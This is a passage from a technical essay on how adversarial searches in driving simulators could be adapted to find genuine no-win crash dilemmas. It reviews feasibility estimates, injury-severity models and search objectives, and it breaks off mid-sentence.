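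A drop in collisions does not show that the boundary is in the right place, since any restriction that made the attackers gentler could also reduce collisions. When Chen and colleagues plotted the region, the infeasible part grew as the car went faster, which is reassuring. They also acknowledge that the learned region is unstable when they change the training settings, which they attribute mainly to a shortage of data. This instability is a serious weakness for anyone trying to establish that a particular case is hopeless.

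*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines the same approach with a model of real traffic. The model, trained on recordings published by Waymo, ranks the moves a chosen vehicle might make next. SaFeR takes the 20 most likely moves and selects the one that brings the vehicle closest to the test car without pushing the test car out of its feasible region. If all 20 would push it out, SaFeR selects the move with the lowest estimated V*.

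Cui and colleagues first tested the resulting scenes by making the test car repeat its recorded path without reacting, and it collided in 76.1 per cent of the Waymo scenes. They then let a driving program control the car, and it avoided failure in 86.5 per cent. Without the feasibility limit, the non-reacting car collided in 82.7 per cent of scenes, and the program avoided failure in 52.7 per cent. The limit therefore removed many scenes that the program could not solve and had a much smaller effect on how threatening the scenes were.

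That still leaves 13.5 per cent of the scenes unsolved, but these may not be hopeless, because Cui and colleagues tried only one driving program on them. That program also collected a third of the data from which the network learned the feasible region, so the region may partly reflect what the program can do. FREA has a similar overlap between the driver in its training data and the driver in its main test.

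A situation may have a way out even if a few drivers fail in it many times, and one successful run would prove that it does. Testers can't try every sequence of actions, because there are too many. SaFeR divides a vehicle's possible moves at each step into 63 accelerations and 63 turning rates, which gives 3,969 combinations. If a tester divided the test car's choices as finely and allowed it a new choice every half-second, two seconds of driving would have about 250 trillion possible sequences. Zhao and colleagues note that when a scenario never produces a safe result, testers need to do extra work to confirm that a safe result is impossible.

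### Why data from one driver can mislead

Cui and colleagues, following Chen and colleagues, warn that data from a car with one fixed driving policy show only part of the largest feasible region. If the recorded car always brakes in its lane and never swerves, the data contain no examples of escape by swerving, so every state from which swerving is the only escape will look hopeless. The network may have learned correctly what happened to that car but still misjudge whether a car could escape.

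Both teams deal with this by collecting data from more than one driving program and learning from the better actions of each. This helps, but they cannot reliably learn a manoeuvre that none of the programs made. If all of the programs avoid steering sharply at speed, the estimated region will probably still be too small.

In crash testing, this error loses some usable tests, because the generator avoids situations that a better driver could have handled. In a search for no-win situations, it would add those situations to the collection, and people might debate whom the car should hit when it could have avoided everyone. Before using a learned region for this purpose, testers should at least try their candidates on drivers with quite different habits, including one built to make emergency manoeuvres.

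### ScenePilot's physical score

In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise FREA's feasible region for depending on the car's controller. The region as defined does not depend on the controller, because V* covers every possible way of driving, but the learned estimate can depend on the controllers that supplied the data. ScenePilot avoids the problem by calculating a score, σ, from the positions and speeds of the two vehicles every tenth of a second.

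The calculation starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's published rules for safe distances. Those rules allow for a reaction time and assume fairly gentle braking. Ruan and colleagues remove the reaction time and let both vehicles brake as hard as the model permits. For vehicles approaching head-on, the minimum distance is the sum of their stopping distances. When one vehicle is following the other, it is either the difference between their stopping distances or the distance the rear vehicle needs to slow to the front one's speed without touching it, whichever is larger.

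A car that is too close to brake may still be able to steer. ScenePilot therefore estimates the time t until the first contact and credits the vehicles with the extra separation they could gain in the other direction by then, ½at². If the remaining space falls short of the minimum by a fraction p lengthwise and a fraction q sideways, the score is

$$\sigma = 1 - \sqrt{p^2 + q^2}$$

Ruan and colleagues take a negative σ to mean that no combination of braking and steering can prevent the collision. The formula doesn't justify so strong a claim, because σ is calculated without testing any manoeuvres. A shortfall of 60 per cent in both directions gives a σ of 0.15, which counts as feasible. If the sideways shortfall rises to 90 per cent, σ falls to −0.08 and the situation counts as hopeless. The formula is a quick way to combine two measurements, and σ may reach zero before or after the collision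 becomes unavoidable.

The result also depends on the assumed braking rate. ScenePilot limits the test car's braking to 3.0 metres per second squared, less than half the rate that Ghazal and colleagues assume. At 15 m/s, a car braking at 3.0 needs 37.5 metres to stop, while one braking at 6.5 needs 17.3. A negative score may therefore mean only that a car limited to gentle braking could not have escaped.

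ScenePilot trains its attacking vehicle to raise the car's estimated risk of collision while keeping σ above a chosen margin. If σ is below the margin or about to fall below it, the training focuses on raising σ. Ruan and colleagues found that the car crashed less often at higher margins. In a sample of scenarios, it crashed in 37.6 per cent of runs with margins between 0 and 0.1, in 7.0 per cent between 0.3 and 0.35, and in none at 0.35.

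A further experiment in the same work suggests that retraining the system and checking whether it still crashes is a more convincing test than the score. The car's original software crashed in 85.4 per cent of a set of difficult scenes on routes held back from training. After extra training on ScenePilot's scenes from other routes, it crashed in 7.2 per cent. Crashes were therefore avoidable in more than nine in ten of the difficult scenes. Some of the improvement may have come from caution, since long training can produce a car that just stops. Ruan and colleagues guarded against this by considering only versions that completed more than 30 per cent of the route.

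Testers looking for no-win situations could train a driver on their candidate cases and discard every case it learns to handle without serious harm. This would not prove that the remaining cases are no-win situations, but it would show that a driver trained on them did not learn to avoid serious harm.

### Testing for several dangers at once

A more basic limitation for finding dilemmas is that these methods mostly assess one pair of vehicles at a time. SaFeR's version of h measures only the distance between the test car and the attacking vehicle. ScenePilot calculates σ for the car and one adversary. FREA learned from the distance to the nearest surrounding vehicle, but when there are several attackers, it assesses the threat from each one separately.

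In the narrow street example at the start of the first section, the car has a pedestrian ahead, a cyclist on the left and parked vans on the right. It could avoid the pedestrian by steering left if the cyclist were not there, and it could avoid the cyclist by staying in its lane if the pedestrian were not there. A pairwise test, which checks the car against one person at a time, would therefore classify both collisions as avoidable, even though the car has no safe way past the two people together. In many dilemmas, escaping one harm leads to another, so a pairwise test could discard some of the cases that the search is meant to find.

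To correct this, testers would need a version of h that turns positive whenever the car hits anything that matters, including people, walls and vehicles that are not attacking it. They might also want h to turn positive when the car breaks an important rule. Chen and colleagues show an attacking vehicle crossing a solid yellow line, and say such violations are expected because their model has no map details. If the test car's model has the same gap, driving along a crowded pavement may count as a safe escape.

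A fuller h would need more information about each state and more training data. A tester could avoid most of this by using a pairwise test, which takes little compute, to narrow thousands of scenes to a short list, and then trying many combinations of steering and braking on each scene that remains. This would work only if the pairwise test didn't discard scenes with several people nearby.

### From collisions to injuries

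Avoiding every collision is too strict a standard for a good option. FREA's h is 18 whether the car brushes another vehicle at walking pace or hits it at 60 mph. If a car can avoid a child only by scraping a parked van, a collision is unavoidable, but scraping the van is obviously the better option.

The expected-harm formula from the first section can make this distinction if the tester applies it to each person separately:

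$$H_i(a) = \sum_{x} s_i(x)\,P(x \mid a)$$

Here H_i(a) is the expected harm to person i if the car takes action a, and s_i(x) is how badly outcome x would injure that person. Each person has a separate value because a single total would not show who bears the risk.

The driving software in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* calculates expected collision severity separately for each road user. A cyclist who collides with a car is likely to be hurt much more badly than the people inside it. Road users can also differ in how uncertain they are, for example when one driver is in another's blind spot. The researchers compared a car that minimised only its own risk with one that gave equal weight to its own risk and the average risk to others. The second car's own risk was 7.5 to 8.7 per cent higher, while the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4 to 22.3 per cent lower.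 These figures depend on how well the other road users could predict the car's movements, a value the researchers had to set by hand.

Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, estimate injuries for a car that must hit either a rigid barrier or a group of pedestrians. The car brakes as hard as it can in both cases. They estimate pedestrian injuries from the impact speed and passenger injuries from how far the front of the car crumples. They treat crumpling of more than 0.59 metres as high risk because the damage may reach the passenger compartment. They then convert both estimates to a common injury cost so that the car can choose the path with the lower cost. In one of their simulations, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² is still moving at 17.3 m/s when it reaches a target 10 metres away.

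Pickering and Burnham value everyone equally and want the car to take the path with the lowest total cost. Software that does this will nearly always choose a path, even when every option is bad, so its output alone can't be used to identify dilemmas. The tester also needs a severity threshold and a way to remove options that are plainly worse than others.

A situation is no-win if every available action either exposes somebody to serious expected harm or breaks an important rule. Testing for this requires a threshold for how much expected harm to one person counts as serious, and a separate ranking of rules by importance. Without the threshold, every car journey would count as no-win, because all driving carries some risk.

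The tester then compares the remaining actions in pairs. One action dominates another if it is at least as good for everybody, breaks no additional rule, and is better for at least one person. For the stopped car about to be hit from behind, creeping forward dominates standing still as long as nobody is in the way. The tester removes every dominated action. If at least two distinct actions remain, the situation is a dilemma. If only one remains, the car should take it, even if the outcome is terrible.

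### A worked example: a pedestrian 12 metres ahead

Suppose that a car with one passenger is travelling at 15 m/s, about 34 mph, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead. The car can brake in its lane or swerve towards a wall, which it would reach after 10 metres. If the brakes respond instantly, a car with initial speed v that brakes at rate a over a distance d slows to

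$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$$

Braking at 6.5 m/s², the car needs 17.3 metres to stop. If it doesn't swerve, it hits the pedestrian at √(225 − 156), or about 8.3 m/s (30 km/h). If it swerves, it hits the wall at √(225 − 130), or about 9.7 m/s.

The second figure is optimistic because it assumes full braking during the swerve. Tyres have limited grip, and steering uses some of it. If the tyres can provide 6.5 m/s² in total and the swerve uses 4 m/s², about 5.1 m/s² is left for braking, and the car reaches the wall at 11.1 m/s.

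The results also depend on the assumed braking rate. The table compares ScenePilot's limit, the rate used by Ghazal and colleagues, and the dry-road rate from the first section.

| Braking rate (m/s²) | Stopping distance from 15 m/s | Speed on reaching the pedestrian from 15 m/s | Stopping distance from 11 m/s | Speed on reaching the pedestrian from 11 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 37.5 m | 12.4 m/s | 20.2 m | 7.0 m/s |
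| 6.5 | 17.3 m | 8.3 m/s | 9.3 m | stops in time |
| 8.0 | 14.1 m | 5.7 m/s | 7.6 m | stops in time |

To find out whether the moment at 15 m/s is a dilemma, the tester has to estimate the injuries each impact speed would cause. Pickering and Burnham cite British studies in which about a third of severe pedestrian injuries occurred at impact speeds below 30 km/h. An impact at about that speed can therefore be serious, but the tester needs the chance that a pedestrian hit at 30 km/h will be severely injured, which can't be determined from a share of all severe injuries. The next table therefore uses invented probabilities of serious injury.

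| Action | Pedestrian | Passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue without braking | 70% | 1% |
| Brake in lane | 25% | 1% |
| Brake and swerve into the wall | 0% | 10% |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, every action exposes somebody to serious risk. Braking in lane dominates continuing without braking, since it is better for the pedestrian and no worse for the passenger. Neither of the remaining two actions dominates the other, so the situation is a dilemma.

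If the threshold were 15 per cent, hitting the wall would count as acceptable and the situation would no longer be no-win. The same would be true if the car were empty, because the crash would injure nobody. A test for dilemmas therefore cannot rely on physics alone, and testers should report how many of their cases stop being no-win when they move the threshold.

### How earlier choices create no-win moments

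If the same car had been travelling at 11 m/s, about 25 mph, it would have stopped in 9.3 metres with 2.7 metres to spare. Nobody would have been hurt, and the choice between the pedestrian and the wall would not have arisen. A delay of about a quarter of a second before braking would use up that margin, but engineers can measure the delay and choose a speed that allows for it.

At the lower speed, the car would take 9.1 seconds to pass 100 metres of parked vehicles instead of 6.7. People could reasonably disagree about whether slowing down is worth the extra 2.4 seconds, but that is a much easier question than whether to hit a pedestrian or injure a passenger. The answer would also apply every time the car drove down a similar street, including the many times when nobody stepped out.

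Every crash becomes unavoidable at some point before impact, so a test applied at the last moment would label almost any crash hopeless. Ruan and colleagues therefore leave out the final 0.8 seconds when they compare how often different generators produce physically impossible situations.

A fixed window can cause the opposite error. In this example, the car hits the pedestrian about one second after the pedestrian appears, so the two-second window used by Ghazal and colleagues would include a second when the road ahead was clear. If the clear stretch was longer than about 19 metres, their check would classify the crash as avoidable, even though no pedestrian was visible during that first second. The row of parked vans was a good reason to slow down, but not to make an emergency stop.

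Testers can rewind each case in short steps and repeat the search for a safe action at every step. They should record the last moment when a safe action existed, what the car could have known by then, and what drawbacks the action would have had on an ordinary day. If the car had some warning, such as parked vans or a school, the case should first go to the engineers who set the car's speed. If the only escape required knowing the future, as it might when an oncoming bus suddenly crosses the centre line, the case is a better candidate for a debate about whom to protect.

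Slowing down will not remove every such case. PAFOT's share of avoidable crashes barely changed between the two speed settings, which is a hint that some kinds of collision depend little on the car's own speed. Even starting at 11 m/s, the car in the example would hit a pedestrian who stepped out eight metres ahead, at about 4.1 m/s. If it had started at 15 m/s, it would hit the pedestrian at 11.0 m/s.

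## How to search a driving simulator for no-win situations

An adversarial search is a quicker way to look for no-win situations than changing simulated traffic at random and checking every result, because nothing would happen in most of the random scenes. The search alters a scenario, runs it, scores how badly things went for the tested system, and uses the scores to decide what to alter next. Engineers have built many such searches to find faults in driving software. The searches differ in what they are allowed to change and which outcomes they score highly, and both matter to anyone who wants to reuse them to find dilemmas.

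### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with a batch of random scenarios, keeps those with the best scores, and combines and alters them to produce the next batch. *PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) uses it to cause crashes on a simulated road. The method places a three-by-three grid around the ego vehicle, with cells one car long and one lane wide. A scenario is a list of instructions for two other cars, and each instruction gives a cell to move to and a speed. A car may move only to a neighbouring cell.

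The program tries to minimise four measurements, which are combined into a score: the shortest estimated time to a collision, the closest approach, the room left to manoeuvre, and the time the scenario took to go wrong. It creates new scenarios by swapping cars between two existing ones or replacing a single instruction with a random one, and it keeps the top quarter of each batch for the next. When a scenario does especially well, the program tries many small variations of it. When scores stop improving, it starts again from random scenarios.

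PAFOT generated 4,945 scenarios over ten runs, and the ego vehicle crashed in 3,981 of them, or about 80 per cent. The crash rate was 56 per cent for AV-Fuzzer, an older evolutionary tool, and 25 per cent for random instructions. PAFOT's score doesn't take into account who caused a crash or whether the ego vehicle could have avoided it. Ghazal and colleagues, who compared PAFOT with their own generator, suspect that in some runs it began placing a car right beside the ego vehicle, which caused a burst of almost instant collisions. Such crashes are of little use for judging the driving software, and they would also make poor dilemmas.

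Breeding from the best scenarios also tends to fill each batch with near-copies. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 100 consecutive AV-Fuzzer scenarios and found that most of the collisions were of one type. Their method first searches for conflicts, which they define as two vehicles reaching the same place within three seconds of each other. Conflicts are much more common than crashes, so the program has a wider choice of scenarios to develop.

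In this method, each of the other cars has a speed and a manoeuvre for every second of the run: go straight, change to the left lane, or change to the right. If a car and the ego vehicle pass through the same place between 3 and 15 seconds apart, the program can raise or lower the car's speed by 1 m/s from the start of the run to narrow the gap. The score is simply the number of conflicts. After five rounds, the program takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into crashes. It now makes sharper changes just before a conflict, such as cutting a car's speed by 2 to 6 m/s in the last second, and uses a different score:

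$$F = (3 - g_{\text{mean}}) + (3 - g_{\min})$$

Here g_mean is the average time gap across the conflicts, g_min is the smallest gap, and 3 is the limit in seconds. Two conflicts with gaps of one and two seconds score 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. If the program halves the shorter gap, the score rises to 4.25.

On a straight road, with Baidu's Apollo software driving the ego vehicle, this search found an average of 310 collisions of 11 types in 1,600 attempts. AV-Fuzzer found 302 collisions, but of only 5 types. Without the search for conflicts, the team found 197 collisions of 7 types. They sorted the collisions by eye, so the exact type counts are debatable, but the differences are large.

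Counting conflicts could help in a search for dilemmas, which often need two threats at once. The average number of conflicts per scenario rose from 3 to 12 during the search. But this total includes conflicts at different moments and repeated conflicts with the same car, so a tester would have to count only those that happen together and involve different people. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also keep only the collisions that the ego vehicle caused. If another car is behind it in the same lane, their program ignores that conflict, since a crash would probably be the other driver's fault. This excludes cases such as Goodall's stopped car with a truck approaching from behind.

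### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely crash. At each time step, a program chooses how the pedestrians accelerate and how large the errors in the car's sensors are. It learns to choose better through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Researchers first applied the method to collision avoidance in aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, with this reward:

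$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if there is a collision} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out first} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here d is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian when time runs out. M measures how unusual the chosen movements and sensor errors are under a model in which pedestrians hold their course on average. The reward is never positive, so the program scores highest when it causes a crash with the most ordinary behaviour possible. A pedestrian who suddenly sprints sideways lowers the reward much more than one who drifts slightly off course. The distance term helps early in training, when most runs end without a crash, because it gives a near miss a higher reward than a wide one.

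The program found a real weakness in the driving model, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road and so reacted late to anyone stepping quickly off the kerb. But the method also produced many crashes that were not the car's fault. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, took 1,000 runs from a trained program and checked the crashes against Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rules that ScenePilot adapts. In the most common kind of crash, the car had broken none of these rules. In one example, the car slowed down as a pedestrian approached, and the pedestrian walked into its side.

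Corso and colleagues dealt with this by adding a blame term, under which a crash counts only if the car responded improperly for more than a set share of the run. In every crash found after this change, the car had responded improperly at some point, and in most of them it had done so for over a quarter of the run. In a typical case, sensor errors caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian without stopping.

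They also ran an experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, in which a failure meant a car coming within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. With the original reward, the program returned 25 failures, all of which involved a pedestrian moving towards a car that had already stopped. The team then rewarded the program for failures that differed from earlier ones. Pedestrians caused 15 of the next 25, a car that braked too little caused 4, and in the other 6 the two cars came too close to each other.

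A blameless crash may still be avoidable, so leaving out the blame term would not turn this into a search for no-win situations. Under the rules, a car that braked properly can be blameless even if it could have steered around the pedestrian. Conversely, a car that approached too fast may be to blame for a crash even if it had no good option in the last second. Blameless crashes are a reasonable place to look for no-win situations, but testers still have to check whether the car could have avoided each one.

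### Language models that write scenarios

In Teach-to-Crash, Ghazal and colleagues keep PAFOT's grid but have two language models write the scenarios. A small model, the student, writes ten at a time. Each scenario gives two cars six instructions, one for every ten seconds of a one-minute run. A separate program discards badly formed scenarios and limits speeds to between 0 and 60 mph. The simulator runs the rest, and the student's next prompt includes the ten most recent results, with a note on whether each collision was avoidable.

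A larger model, the teacher, gives advice only when the search stalls. The program tracks the collision rate and the average time to collision over the last ten scenarios. The collision rate counts as improving if it has reached 90 per cent or risen by at least two percentage points since the last confirmed improvement. For the time to collision, the target is 12 seconds and the required improvement is one second. If either measure falls short, the teacher writes a line of advice for the next batch. In one example, it advises putting one car in front of the ego vehicle and moving the other inward to block escape to the side. This advice nearly describes a no-win situation, although the aim was only to cause a crash.

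Averaged over the two speed settings, the ego vehicle crashed in 91 per cent of these scenarios, compared with 79 per cent of PAFOT's and 64 per cent of those from ChatScene, which turns written descriptions into scenarios without feedback. It is less clear whether the teacher helped. At the higher speed setting, scenarios written with its advice made up 78 per cent of the total and crashed the car slightly less often than the student's unaided ones (90.8 per cent against 92.6 per cent). This comparison may understate the teacher's effect, because it gave advice only when the search was going badly.

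A tester could edit this method's prompt to ask for dilemmas, but that may not be enough. The student is already prompted to prefer avoidable collisions, yet about 60 per cent of its collisions at the higher speed setting failed the avoidability check. One likely reason is that the method doesn't use avoidability to decide when to call the teacher. To search for no-win situations, it would have to measure how bad the best available action was and call the teacher when that measure stopped rising.

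### What existing searches discard

FREA and ScenePilot steer their searches away from no-win situations. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) also search for avoidable collisions, which they define as those that different settings for the car's path planner would have prevented. Industrial testers usually search for a collision first and then for settings that avoid it. Calò and colleagues compared this with searching for both at once. The combined search found more avoidable collisions, sometimes when the two-step search had found none. They explain that a search for collisions alone can converge on crashes too severe for any settings to avoid. Anyone looking for no-win situations could re-examine those crashes, but some may still be avoidable, because one planner's settings cover only a small part of what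 a car could do.

A crash labelled unavoidable may have been avoidable. In *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions*, Babikian, Ficsor and colleagues (2024) worked through the combinations of turns in which other vehicles would cross the path of the car under test at two simulated junctions. They timed the vehicles to arrive together and ran each scenario ten times. Of the 3,730 runs, they set aside 141 because they contained collisions classed as unavoidable. They counted a collision as avoidable only if the car's camera and laser sensor both had the other vehicle in range for at least 90 per cent of the last three seconds. In the 141 runs, therefore, the car had too little warning from its sensors, but the researchers had not tested whether it could physically escape. The vehicles were moving at only about 3 m/s inside the junctions. At that speed, a car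 braking at 6.5 m/s² stops in 0.7 metres, so a car with a wider view might have easily avoided many of these collisions.

Ghodsi, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Characterizing Scenarios for Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, directly check whether the ego vehicle could physically have escaped a crash. To create the crash, they make one or two nearby cars steer or accelerate towards the ego vehicle for three to five seconds. Then they go back to half a second before the impact, calculate every position, heading and speed the ego vehicle could reach at each later step, and delete those that would put it off the road or in contact with another vehicle. If no path continues past the time of the crash, they go back another half-second and try again. The first starting point with a surviving path is the ego vehicle's last chance to avoid the crash.

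This check covers all the other vehicles and the road edges together, so it doesn't share the weakness of tests that consider one pair of vehicles at a time. In 630 runs, the team produced 208 crashes. An ideal car could have avoided more than 90 per cent of them by acting about two seconds before impact. At most about 20 crashes were unavoidable by that point, and the car may have been able to avoid some of those by acting earlier.

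The check keeps the other cars on their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. It can therefore miss a real escape, for example when a driver behind would have braked to let the ego vehicle in. It can also report a false escape, because an attacking car that would have followed the ego vehicle's swerve carries straight on. Ghodsi and colleagues built a version in which the other cars could react, but found that it was slow and used a lot of memory.

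### Reversing the objective

The difference between a search for faults and a search for no-win situations can be written in two lines. Let H(x, a) be the expected harm to the worst-affected person if the ego vehicle takes course of action a in scenario x, and let π be the driving policy of the software actually installed. The usual search looks for

$$\max_{x}\; H(x,\pi)$$

whereas a search for no-win situations would look for

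$$\max_{x}\;\min_{a}\; H(x,a)$$

The minimum in the second expression is the harm that remains when the car takes the best available action. It resembles V*, the best result any driver could achieve, but measures injury instead of distance. The search is for the scenario where this minimum is greatest. Conflicts between driving rules would need a different score.

The table shows both objectives applied to three scenes. The figures are invented percentage chances of serious injury to the worst-affected person. The middle row reuses the previous section's choice between braking towards a pedestrian and swerving into a wall.

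| Scene | What the installed software does | Harm from that action | Harm from the best action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view | Fails to brake | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| A pedestrian steps out, with a wall to one side | Brakes in lane | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| A lorry rams the car from behind while it is boxed in | Stays where it is | 60 | 60 | 0 |

The usual search ranks the failure to brake first, then the lorry, and the dilemma last. Reversing the objective correctly moves the failure to brake to the bottom, but it ranks the lorry above the dilemma, even though the lorry scene is a no-win situation with nothing to decide.

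Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe a similar problem in training software agents to find their way through mazes. One program designs the mazes while an agent learns to solve them. In minimax training, the designer earns more the worse the agent does, which gives it an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. The agent learns nothing useful from these. Dennis and colleagues therefore add a second agent, the antagonist, and reward the designer for the difference between the two agents' results, which they call regret:

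$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{agent in training})$$

U is the total reward an agent collects in the maze. If the goal is unreachable, both agents do equally badly and the designer gets no reward. The designer's reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve but the agent in training cannot.

The last column of the table is the driving equivalent of regret, which is the harm caused by the installed software that the best action would have avoided. The rest of the harm would occur even with the best action. Searches for avoidable crashes target the first part, while a no-win search targets the second, which corresponds to the unreachable goals in the maze experiments. The parallel suggests that no-win scenes will be easy to produce, since adversarial searches already produce them by accident. It will be much harder to find scenes in which the car has a choice worth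 discussing.

The reversed search is still a proposal. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no report of anyone running a reversed search for driving, although earlier or unpublished attempts may exist. The problems and fixes below are therefore inferences from searches built to find ordinary crashes.

### Stopping other vehicles from ramming the car

If the program can move other vehicles without restriction, it can make one chase the ego vehicle until they collide. Every course of action then ends in a crash, so the scene gets a very high score.

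The simplest fix is to limit how hard the other vehicles can accelerate and steer. Ghodsi and colleagues tried three sets of limits, with 210 runs for each. They recorded 107 crashes with the loosest limits, 75 when they halved both, and 26 when they kept the original steering limit but cut the acceleration limit to an eighth. Adaptive stress testing penalizes unusual movements, which has a similar effect, but it still allows an extreme movement if nothing milder causes a crash. Neither measure is enough by itself. In Corso and colleagues' experiment, pedestrians walked into a stopped car despite such a penalty.

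A tester could also apply the blame rules to everyone except the ego vehicle. The program could then use only road users who drive or walk properly, or who make a single common mistake, such as stepping out without looking. This would remove the chases but keep emergencies that start with an ordinary error.

A search can also have driving software control all the vehicles. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents EVITA, a tool for testing automated vehicles that interact with one another. Using Apollo, it produced 53 collisions, 14 of them distinct, while an earlier tool, DoppelTest, produced 30, 4 of them distinct. No vehicle in this kind of search is trying to cause a crash, so deliberate ramming can't explain the collisions. But real roads also have drunk and distracted drivers, and a search without them would miss some of the emergencies that a car should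 be ready for.

### Making sure there is a choice

To exclude scenes like the one with the lorry, the program can check whether changing the action moves the risk from one person to another. After removing every action that another action dominates, it could calculate

$$C(x) = \max_{a,b,i,j}\;\min\{\,H_i(a)-H_i(b),\;\; H_j(b)-H_j(a)\,\}$$

For two actions a and b and two people i and j, we compare how much worse a is than b for i with how much worse b is than a for j, and keep the smaller figure. C is the largest value this figure reaches across all pairs of actions and people. In the example with the wall, braking raises the pedestrian's risk by 25 percentage points and swerving raises the passenger's by 9, so C is 9. In the lorry scene, C is zero because the outcome is always the same. A tester could require C to be at least 5, so that tiny differences in risk do not count as dilemmas.

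This formula leaves out choices in which one option injures somebody and the other breaks an important rule. It also needs a reasonable estimate of each person's injury, which most crash-testing tools don't calculate.

### Starting early enough

A program can also score well by starting the scene just before impact, when no action will help. A possible fix is to require that the ego vehicle have a safe option at the start of the scenario, several seconds before impact. But if H includes every possible course of action from that point, the minimum will be close to zero, because pulling over in advance would avoid the collision, even though doing so requires knowing what is coming. The search would then reject every scene, even one where a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

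The minimum should therefore cover only what a car could have done without knowing the future. One solution is to let the ego vehicle drive normally until the danger becomes visible, and then compare its options from that moment. The program can find that moment by logging when the ego vehicle's sensors first detect the other road user, much as Babikian and colleagues do.

The tester still has to decide what counts as normal driving, because a program that always sent the car past parked vans at 34 mph would create dilemmas that do not arise at 25 mph. The program should repeat each scene at several sensible speeds and record the speeds at which the dilemma disappears.

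### Checking that the best action really is the best

The program can only estimate the minimum, using either a limited set of manoeuvres or a second driving program that looks for an escape. In Dennis and colleagues' method, a weak antagonist makes the regret look smaller than it is, so the designer misses some useful mazes. A weak second driving program causes a worse problem in a reversed search. Whenever it misses an escape, the scene's score is too high, and the search builds on that scene in the next round. After thousands of rounds, the highest-scoring scenes could mostly be ones that the second program handles badly.

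Testers should treat the results as a shortlist and check each scene with finer steps and with drivers that were not used in the search.

PAFOT took 38.7 hours to run 4,945 scenarios, or about 28 seconds each. Trying 100 extra manoeuvres for three seconds each would add 300 seconds per scenario, or about 410 hours in total. To save time, the program can skip any scene that the installed software gets through without seriously harming anyone or breaking an important rule, since this shows that a good action exists. In the remaining scenes, it can stop as soon as it finds a safe manoeuvre, which would happen in most of them if Ghodsi and colleagues' figures are typical.

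### Searching for likely cases instead of the worst

Even with these repairs, maximising harm would favour the most violent scenes, such as multiple crashes at motorway speed. Once a scene passes the threshold for serious harm, extra violence doesn't make it a better subject for discussion. It makes more sense to set harm as a minimum requirement and look for the most likely scenes that meet it:

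$$\max_{x}\; P(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{a} H(x,a) \ge h \;\text{ and }\; C(x) \ge c$$

P(x) is the probability of the scenario, h is the threshold for serious harm, and c is the smallest difference in risk that counts as a choice. The variable a covers only the actions available once the danger is visible.

Adaptive stress testing would be a natural starting point, because its users already define the event they want to find. They could replace "the car hits a pedestrian" with "the car has at least two options left and all of them are bad". The penalty for an unsuccessful run currently depends on the distance between the car and the pedestrian. It should instead depend on how far the harm from the best action fell short of h, so that the program can learn from scenes that were almost dilemmas.

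The search would also need a reward for variety. Without one, it might return hundreds of scenes with the same pedestrian and wall, much as Corso and colleagues' program kept returning a pedestrian who approached a stopped car. Their reward for unfamiliar paths might help, but two scenes with different paths can present the same choice. A better measure of variety would compare scenes by who bears the risk under each option and how the danger arose.

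Researchers could start with less work than a new search by calculating C for crashes that existing tools have already produced and set aside, such as the 20 or so without a late escape in Ghodsi and colleagues' study. If C were zero for nearly all of them, that would suggest that ordinary crash searches rarely produce dilemmas by accident, and that a program has to look for the choice from the start.

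## How to check that a found situation could really happen

A search that rewards harm will sometimes return scenes that could never occur on a real street. Showing these to people would support Anthony and De Freitas's claim that driving dilemmas are contrived. Testers therefore need to ask whether the movements in a scene are physically possible, whether people would behave that way, and how often the scene would arise. A scene can pass one of these checks and fail another. A lorry driver could physically reverse down a motorway at 30 mph, but hardly anyone would. Drivers do fall asleep at the wheel, but very rarely just when an oncoming car has nowhere to go.

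Physical possibility is the easiest to check. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) points out that some collision searches produce vehicles that spin on the spot or make impossible turns to hit the test car. A vehicle at speed v on a curve of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 15 m/s on a 10-metre curve, that is 22.5 m/s², nearly three times what tyres can provide on a dry road. A program can reject such scenes.

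### STRIVE and its model of traffic

A search can keep behaviour realistic by using a traffic prior, a model trained on recorded traffic that estimates how likely a given movement is. Rempe, Philion and colleagues built a search called STRIVE around such a prior in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021). They trained the prior on nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. The model predicts six seconds of movement from a map and the preceding two seconds of movement by every car and truck.

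The model represents each vehicle's future as a list of 32 numbers, called a latent vector. One vector might stand for a gentle lane change and another for a hard stop. The model estimates which vectors are typical in the situation. Its decoder then turns the chosen vectors into movements, one time step at a time, with each vehicle responding to the others. The decoder also applies a simple model of how cars steer, so no vehicle can slide sideways.

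STRIVE starts from a recorded scene, leaves the first two seconds alone, and adjusts the vectors of the other vehicles until one of them hits the test car. It does this by reducing

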